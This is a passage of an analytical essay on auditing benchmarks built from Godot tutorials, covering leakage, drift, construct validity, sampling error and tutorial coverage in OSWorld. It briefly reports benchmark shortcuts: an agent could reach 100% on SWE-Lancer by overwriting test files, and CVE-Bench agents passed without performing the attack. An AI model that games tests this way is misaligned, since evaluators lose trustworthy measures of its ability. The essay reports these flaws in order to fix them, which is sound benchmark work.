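| Check | Leakage | Drift | Missing context | Tests too strict | Tests too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests on the starting state and reference solution | Some | No | No | Some | Some |
| Trace instructions to the tutorial | No | Additions | No | No | No |
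| Match instructions and tests | No | No | Some | Yes | Untested requirements |
| Find an exact basis for each assertion | No | No | Tested details | Yes | No |
| Try other correct and wrong solutions | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Solve the task without the tutorial | Some | No | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Search for pieces of the solution | Copied details | No | No | No | No |
| Repeat the tutorial's steps | No | Additions | Files and earlier steps | Some | No |
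| Remove a necessary input | Yes | No | No | No | Some |
| Run the original's solution on a variant's tests | No | No | No | No | Yes |

None of these checks reliably shows when the tasks leave out a lesson's main point. To find that fault, someone who knows the tutorial has to compare it with all the tasks made from it.

### One flawed task through the whole sequence

Suppose the third video in a series shows how to animate a hero. The narrator selects the second row of hero.png, calls the animation *walk*, gives it "the same speed as before" and makes it play while the player holds the right arrow key. That speed, 12 frames per second, comes from the second video. A drafting agent writes this instruction: "Give the hero an animation named *walk*, using frames 9 to 16 of hero.png at the same speed as before. Add a double jump."

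The tests check for an AnimatedSprite2D node with the right frames, speed and key, and for a double jump. The starting state accidentally includes a backup of the finished scene. The builder leaves the human trial until last because it takes the most time.

1. **Run the tests.** The starting state fails and the reference solution passes, so the task looks sound.
2. **Trace the instruction.** Nothing in the video supports the double jump. The builder removes it and its test.
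3. **Match instruction and tests.** A test uses the right arrow key, which the instruction doesn't mention. The builder adds it.
4. **Check each assertion.** The number 12 isn't in the instruction or the starting state. The builder replaces "the same speed as before" with "12 frames per second".
5. **Try another solution.** Godot can also animate a plain picture node with a tool called AnimationPlayer. The tests reject this, so the builder names AnimatedSprite2D in the instruction, since that is what the lesson teaches.
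6. **Search for leaks.** The search finds the backup scene, and the builder deletes it.
7. **Blank out the picture.** An agent still passes, because the instruction gives the frame numbers. The builder wants to test vision and writes "the walking frames" instead.
8. **Ask a person to solve it.** A Godot developer who hasn't seen the video finds two rows of walking frames, one with a sword and one without. The developer picks the sword and fails. The builder adds "without the sword".

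The ambiguity about the sword appeared only when the builder removed the frame numbers. Fixing one fault can introduce another, so the builder should rerun the checks on the final version.

### How little an audit of 41 tasks can show

Checking a sample takes less work than checking every task, but a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. Chi and colleagues report that 7% of the 41 GameDevBench drafts studied had major issues. They don't give the count, but it must be three, since no other whole number out of 41 rounds to 7%.

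The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate. For an observed share *p* in a sample of *n*, its ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 3/41 and *n* = 41, the interval runs from 2.5% to 19.4%, or about 3% to 19%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for such small counts and would put the lower end below zero.

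The interval corresponds to between 5 and 39 drafts with major issues out of 202. It assumes that the 41 drafts were a random sample, and it doesn't allow for faults that the annotators overlooked.

Even if an audit of 41 released tasks found no faults, the upper end of the interval would still be 8.6%, or nearly 30 of GameDevBench's 333 tasks. To estimate a rate of around 7% to within about 3 percentage points, a builder would have to audit roughly 280 tasks. Reviewing every task, as Chi and colleagues did, is more sensible for a benchmark of this size.

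### Measured and unmeasured benefits

The strongest evidence for any of these checks comes from repairing a benchmark and measuring again, as Zhu and colleagues did with their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist has two main requirements and a third part on how builders report results. The first requirement is that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The second is that it passes the tests if and only if it has solved the task.

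Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Most of this reduction came from fixing the test that looked for the word SLEEP. Trial runs also showed that agents always passed the test for another kind of attack, because they could reach a server without attacking the website. Closing this shortcut lowered their success rates by 10%.

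Zhu and colleagues also assessed ten existing benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed methods of judging results, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Some of the measured errors reflect what an agent could do rather than what agents usually did. In SWE-Lancer, for example, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files, because the password-protected archive that held them still allowed changes. The checklist wouldn't catch a task that had drifted from its source, because none of its items on task design compares the two.

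The only evidence for the audits behind SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a count of suspected faults. It shows that the second audit adds something to the first, but not how many faults both missed. Aggarwal and Hu regraded failed fixes, and their results suggest that overly strict tests can lower agents' scores by many points.

Other recommended checks are sensible but have no measured benefit of their own. Chi and colleagues don't report how many faults they found with their checklist or their question to failed agents. SkillsBench kept 87 of 400 submissions, but that figure doesn't separate rejections for leakage from rejections for other reasons. Yang and colleagues report better results after training on their tasks, but this doesn't isolate the effect of having a separate agent write the tests. Nobody seems to have measured how much drift reviewers catch by tracing instructions to a transcript.

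A builder could measure these benefits by planting known faults in sound tasks. For example, the builder might add an untaught jump to 20 tasks, remove a necessary number from 20 others and put a finished scene in another 20, then count how many of these faults each check finds. Running the same checks on the unaltered tasks would show how often they raise false alarms.

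## What a score on tutorial-built tasks shows

The highest score that Chi and colleagues report on GameDevBench is 53.8%, by Gemini 3 Pro with extra tools for taking screenshots and recording video. The score means only that the agent passed 179 of 333 tasks, but most people who read such a score want to know how good the agent is at making games. How well they can judge this from the score depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability that people take it to measure.

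### Construct validity

The idea comes from psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists assume people have and that shows in their test results. Suppose students who score high on a questionnaire also sweat more when told they have failed an exam. The questionnaire may measure how prone they are to anxiety, or it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would mind failing more. If high scorers also seem tense to their friends, and their scores are unrelated to their career goals, anxiety becomes the likelier explanation.

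If a tester cares only about a definite set of tasks, it is enough to define the set and sample it systematically, which Cronbach and Meehl call content validity. That would be enough for a company that only wanted to know how many Godot tutorial exercises an agent can do. Construct validity matters when someone treats the same score as a sign of something broader that no set of tasks fully captures, such as skill at game development.

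Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), stresses that validity belongs to what people conclude from a score, not to the test itself. GameDevBench scores could therefore support one conclusion well and another badly. Messick describes two main threats, and expects every test to have some of both:

- **Construct underrepresentation.** The test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the ability.
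- **Construct-irrelevant variance.** Scores differ for reasons unrelated to the ability, because something makes the test too easy or too hard for some of the people taking it.

### Leakage, drift and missing context as threats to validity

Leakage makes a task easier for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Messick gives two causes of this. One is a clue in the wording of a question, which in a tutorial-built task could be an instruction that lists the positions of the walking frames. The other is material that some people already know, as when a musician in a sight-reading test is given a piece they have practised. A model trained on the tutorial's finished project has the same advantage.

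Missing context makes a task hard for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Messick gives the example of a subject-knowledge test that poor readers fail because the questions are hard to read. An agent that fails because the task never states the required name of a node is in a similar position, except that the information it needs is missing rather than hard to read.

Drift can cause either threat. If the tasks leave out a lesson's main point, such as the crusader's direction code, the benchmark underrepresents what the tutorial teaches. If a task adds a jump that the tutorial never mentions, the jump is irrelevant to a claim about how well agents do what the tutorial teaches, but it may be relevant to a claim about how well they make games.

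A single fault can also pose both threats. Listing the frame positions lets an agent with poor vision pass and means the task no longer tests vision.

Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". Skill at explaining mathematics, for instance, is irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a broader test of mathematical competence. Godot's file format raises a similar question in GameDevBench. GPT-5.4 attached a setting for its rain effect to the wrong part of a scene file, a mistake that Godot's editor wouldn't have allowed. This failure matters to someone who plans to have agents edit project files directly, but it is much less relevant to whether the model understands how to build a rain effect.

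### Faults that cancel out

Leaked tasks raise a score and broken ones lower it, so a benchmark can have many of both and still produce a believable average. Suppose an agent would pass 40% of the tasks if they were all sound, but 10% leak their solutions and another 10% are broken, for example by omitting a necessary name. If the agent passes 95% of the leaked tasks, 5% of the broken ones and 40% of the rest, it scores 42% overall.

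| Tasks | Share of the benchmark | Pass rate | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 40% | 32.0 |
| Leaked | 10% | 95% | 9.5 |
| Broken | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| All | 100% | | 42.0 |

The agent scores 42%, only 2 points above its true score of 40%, although a fifth of the benchmark is faulty. The leaks add 5.5 points and the broken tasks subtract 3.5.

Fixing only one kind of fault would make the score less accurate. The agent would get 32.5 out of 90, or 36.1%, if the builders removed only the leaked tasks, and 46.1% if they removed only the broken ones.

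The faults also bring models' scores closer together. With the same pass rates on faulty tasks, an agent that would pass 20% of sound tasks scores 26%, and one that would pass 80% scores 74%. The difference shrinks from 60 points to 48, but the better agent still scores higher.

Leaks can change the ranking of models when they help some more than others. Suppose a second agent would pass 44% of sound tasks but gets no help from the leaks, perhaps because it never saw the tutorials in training. It also passes 44% of the leaked tasks, so its score is 35.2 + 4.4 + 0.5 = 40.1%. It scores about 2 points lower than the first agent, even though its pass rate on sound tasks is 4 points higher.

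None of this is visible in the average score, but results for individual tasks may help. For example, a task is worth checking for a leak if weak models pass it as often as strong ones.

### How often benchmark builders defend their scores

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see how well the builders had supported their claims about the scores. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, most of them from 2018 to 2024, and filtered these by keyword, with GPT-4o mini and then by hand. Twenty-nine experts answered 21 questions about the remaining benchmarks.

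| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defining what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Giving some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Comparing results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Comparing the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Using complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even where builders gave a definition, the reviewers considered it contested in nearly half of the cases. Nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere.

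These figures are approximate. Two experts who independently reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also stops at 2024 and excludes benchmarks that require audio or video, so the figures may not hold for the agent benchmarks of 2026.

Most of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations apply to tutorial-built tasks. One is to define the ability being tested and measure its parts separately. Chi and colleagues partly do this by reporting results for four skills, although GPT-5-mini assigned the tasks to skills. Another recommendation is to keep other abilities from affecting the score, for example by testing them on their own. For GameDevBench, that could mean first checking whether an agent can write a valid scene file when told exactly what to put in it.

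The advice on sampling gives the example of exams that ban calculators. Examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's results on those exams don't predict how it handles awkward numbers. Tutorial makers probably also choose tidy drawings and small projects so that viewers can follow along.

Bean and colleagues recommend dealing with contamination by keeping some tasks private and checking whether the source material is in common training data. Chi and colleagues released all their tasks publicly, and their test for memorised tutorials covered only the transcripts, not the finished projects.

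They also give no margins of error. If the 333 tasks were an independent random sample, the 95% interval around 53.8% would run from about 48% to 59%. The real uncertainty is larger because more than half of the tasks are variants of others. GPT-5.4 came second with 52.0%, six tasks behind Gemini 3 Pro, so it is unclear which is better.

Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring how well models do school mathematics, but say its builders should be clearer about any claim that it measures logical reasoning. The same kind of question arises when people treat a GameDevBench score, which comes from short Godot exercises, as a measure of game development.

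### What GameDevBench's scores seem to measure

Chi and colleagues designed GameDevBench to test whether agents can combine programming with an understanding of images and animation. According to Cronbach and Meehl, one way to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure is to predict which groups would score differently if it did, and then compare their scores. If GameDevBench measures this combined ability, agents should do worse on tasks that involve more visual work and better when they can see what they have made.

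The scores come from the ICML 2026 version, and the models tested are no longer new. The Claude models, for example, date from autumn 2025. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, already includes the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Current models may therefore score much higher than 53.8%.

Results by skill mostly fit the first prediction. Eight agents with the visual tools averaged 51.4% on gameplay logic, 38.4% on 3D graphics, 33.0% on 2D graphics and 32.0% on user interfaces. Chi and colleagues attribute the low scores to the need to understand images and other media.

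Another plausible explanation is that gameplay tasks often involve writing scripts, and models have been trained on a lot of code. The other tasks involve more work on Godot's trees of nodes, which an agent can get wrong even if it understands every picture. The user-interface tasks have the lowest average, yet the published example, a set of menus for a horror game, gives the panel positions and font size in numbers.

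The analysis of failures also suggests that agents struggle with structure. Chi and colleagues had a language model classify the failures of the four best setups. Nodes were missing or misplaced in 63.4% of failures, and methods, properties or signals were missing in 36.2%. The most common problems on the visual list were wrong shaders and wrong shader settings, each found in 22.6%. Agents chose the wrong part of a sheet of drawings in 15.3%. A failure could have more than one label, so we can't add up each list and compare the totals. Still, poor vision is probably not the main reason these agents fail.

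The averages by skill also don't match the overall scores. Weighted by the number of tasks in each category, they come to about 38%, but the same eight agents averaged about 33% on the full benchmark. The agents averaged 39% on the core tasks, so Chi and colleagues may have calculated the skill averages mainly from those. The order of the skills may well be right, but the exact gaps between them are uncertain.

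The results fit the second prediction better, at least for one model. GPT-5.4's score rose from 41.1% to 52.0% when it could take screenshots of the editor and had instructions for recording the game. The gain was 7 points on the core tasks and 14 on the variants, which the reviewers had made to test visual understanding. We would expect a larger gain on the variants if the images themselves were helping.

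The results from other models provide weaker support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro 3.7, while Gemini 3 Flash lost 1.3. Gemini 3 Pro also gained more on the core tasks (about 6 points) than on the variants (2), the opposite of GPT-5.4's pattern.

With the visual tools, GPT-5.4's median token use per task also rose from 188,000 to 865,000, and its median cost from $0.16 to $0.52. It may have improved partly because it ran the game more often and checked its work, which could have helped even without pictures. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, most of an apparent benefit from tutorials came from checking and extra attempts. Researchers could test this explanation for GPT-5.4 by having it check its work equally often using only text, such as error messages and lists of nodes.

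Each score also depends on the program that runs the model. Gemini 3 Flash scored 45.4% in Google's own command-line program but 30.3% on the same tasks in OpenHands, an open-source alternative, probably because the model and OpenHands had incompatible editing tools. That 15-point gap reflects a difficulty unrelated to game development.

### What a run without images would add

The prompt told agents that they could use images and videos, even in the runs without the visual tools. Chi and colleagues don't report a blind baseline, with the pictures blanked out.

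A run with the pictures blanked would help decide between the two explanations for the low 2D scores. If agents fail 2D tasks because they misread pictures, they must be getting some visual information from the pictures when they pass, so blanking them should lower 2D scores a lot and barely change gameplay logic scores. If both scores stay about the same, the agents were passing without using the pictures, and the gap between the skills must have another cause.

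Testing with blank pictures would also show how much of the total score depends on vision. If an agent scores 41% normally and 30% with blank pictures, nearly three quarters of its score requires no visual information, and only the remaining 11 points can be evidence of visual ability. The project includes images, sounds, fonts or similar files for 82.4% of the tasks, but we can't tell from this how many tasks an agent could solve without opening them.

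### From "solved 53.8%" to "can do game development"

The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed writing out the steps between a score and a conclusion so that people can check each one. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, explains his distinction between the tasks a test might reasonably have included and the wider domain. *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical and other educators, sets out the steps from a single observation to the whole test, and from the test to real life.

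For GameDevBench, the argument could run as follows:

1. Gemini 3 Pro passed 53.8% of the tasks.
2. The tests score correctly, so the agent did what the instructions asked in about that share of tasks.
3. The tasks represent tutorial exercises, so it would do about as well on other exercises from Godot tutorials.
4. Tutorial exercises represent the work of making games.
5. The agent can therefore do game development, or at least about half of it.

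### Whether the tests score correctly

Nobody has published an audit of the finished tasks. Some drafts had faults that could have made a good solution fail, and a weak test may also have let a bad one pass.

Chi and colleagues could reply that they repaired the common faults and that people then reviewed every task. The remaining errors may also partly cancel out in the average, but that doesn't correct the results for particular models or skills.

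The tests need to be more accurate when the models being compared have close scores. Qwen3.5-397B scored 5.1% with the visual tools, nearly 49 points below Gemini 3 Pro. Faulty tests could hardly produce a gap of that size, since they would have to favour one model on about half of the benchmark. But a few faulty tests could easily reverse the order of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

### Whether the tasks represent tutorial exercises

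Systematic sampling would require a list of Godot tutorials to draw from. Chi and colleagues instead started from popular videos and one website, and steered their drafting agent towards nodes and settings.

The mix of skills in the benchmark affects the score. Gameplay logic makes up 19.8% of the tasks, and the eight agents did best on it. If it made up half of the benchmark and the other three skills made up equal shares of the rest, the agents' average would rise from about 38% to 43% with no change in ability.

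One reply is to narrow the claim. The tasks may represent scene-building exercises from popular Godot 4 tutorials with public code, and performance on those is still useful to know. Another reply is that the method could be repeated with different tutorials. If the same agents had about the same scores and ranking on the new tasks, the choice of tutorials would matter less.

### Whether tutorial exercises represent the work

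The weakest step is inferring from a score that an agent can develop a whole game. GameDevBench's starting projects are mostly small, with a median of 10 files and 204 lines of code. None of the tasks requires the agent to create art or sound, decide what the game should be like, or find out whether anyone enjoys playing it.

*OSWORLD 2.0*, from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, gives a reason to expect this narrowness in anything made from public material. Companies rarely publish their real working procedures, which often involve sensitive data, private tools or specialised conventions. Public material tends to consist of introductory tutorials and isolated problems, not complete jobs that span several programs. About 90% of the benchmark's 108 tasks therefore came from trained annotators, who used tutorials and online discussions for ideas but designed the tasks and prepared the files themselves.

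Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of the original OSWorld, but only 20.6% of those in the new benchmark. The median time a person needs for a task also rose, from about two minutes to 1.6 hours. The drop in score shows that success on short tasks can greatly overstate success on long ones. It doesn't directly compare tutorial-built tasks with real work, because the original OSWorld drew on several sources.

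Part of the drop comes from strict scoring. A task in the new benchmark has 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent must pass all of them to complete it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% with credit for partial work.

An agent that passes about half of GameDevBench's tasks may finish far fewer than half of the games it attempts, so its score doesn't show that it can do "half" of game development. Suppose a small game requires ten pieces of work, each like a GameDevBench task. An agent that gets each one right 53.8% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only 0.2% of the time. The rate would be higher in real work, because the agent can notice a mistake and try again, or a person can step in.

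Tutorial exercises might predict how well an agent does a whole job even if they don't resemble it, just as a piano teacher can learn a lot from hearing a pupil play scales. An agent that can't set up an animation when asked probably can't build a game full of them. Confirming that scores on exercises predict performance on whole jobs would take evidence such as agents' results on both tutorial exercises and complete games. GameCraft-Bench could supply the results on complete games.

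Success on one benchmark doesn't necessarily carry over to another that resembles it. Design2Code, a benchmark of building web pages from pictures, and GameDevBench both involve code and images, but Kimi K2.5 solved 91.3% of Design2Code and only 18.9% of GameDevBench without the visual tools.

### How many everyday tasks have a tutorial

OSWorld offers another way to examine how tutorials relate to ordinary work, because three groups of researchers looked for tutorials that match its tasks. Their counts of matches differ widely.

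| Study | Tasks with a tutorial | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| *R-WoM* | 85 of 361 (24%) | Official documentation with explicit instructions for the task's goal |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 110 of 360 (31%) | One web tutorial that covered the whole task and that a person followed to a correct result |
| Liu and colleagues | 211 of 361 (58%) | At least one YouTube video that a model judged helpful |

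The main text of *R-WoM* reports 87 tasks. The difference is trivial and arises because the researchers excluded slightly different sets of tasks that require Google Drive or that websites block.

The video count is the highest mainly because it uses the loosest standard. Liu and colleagues searched for English videos under ten minutes. A model checked the transcript and ten frames of each promising video, and kept the video if it showed relevant operations in the right program. For a task involving two programs, the model could search for each one separately. A video about filling blank cells in a spreadsheet could therefore count for a task that also requires several other steps.

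Nguyen and colleagues counted a task as having no tutorial if it required combining two pages, even when both pages were excellent. The standard in *R-WoM* would have excluded a good lesson by an enthusiast.

The 31% is the most relevant figure for a builder who wants to make each task from one tutorial. It suggests that roughly two thirds of OSWorld's tasks would have been hard to obtain that way. The share for everyday computer work could be higher or lower, because OSWorld isn't a random sample of that work and some of its tasks came from tutorials.

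The missing tasks matter more because they seem to be harder for agents than the others. With a tutorial for every task and three actions to choose from at each step, Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded on 72.6% of the 110 tasks that had a suitable web tutorial. Its best overall result with this method was 57.4%, so it succeeded on at most about 51% of the other 250. Jobs that can be explained on one web page are probably easier. Better tutorials don't explain the gap, since Gemini's tutorials worked almost as well on the same 110 tasks.

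*R-WoM* reports a contrary result. Given no tutorials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 28.5% of the tasks for which tutorials were available and on 32.3% in a separate test where they were scarce. But the difference is small, and the paper's main text doesn't specify exactly which tasks were in the second test. Running several current models without tutorials on both the 110 tasks and the other 250 would give a clearer answer.
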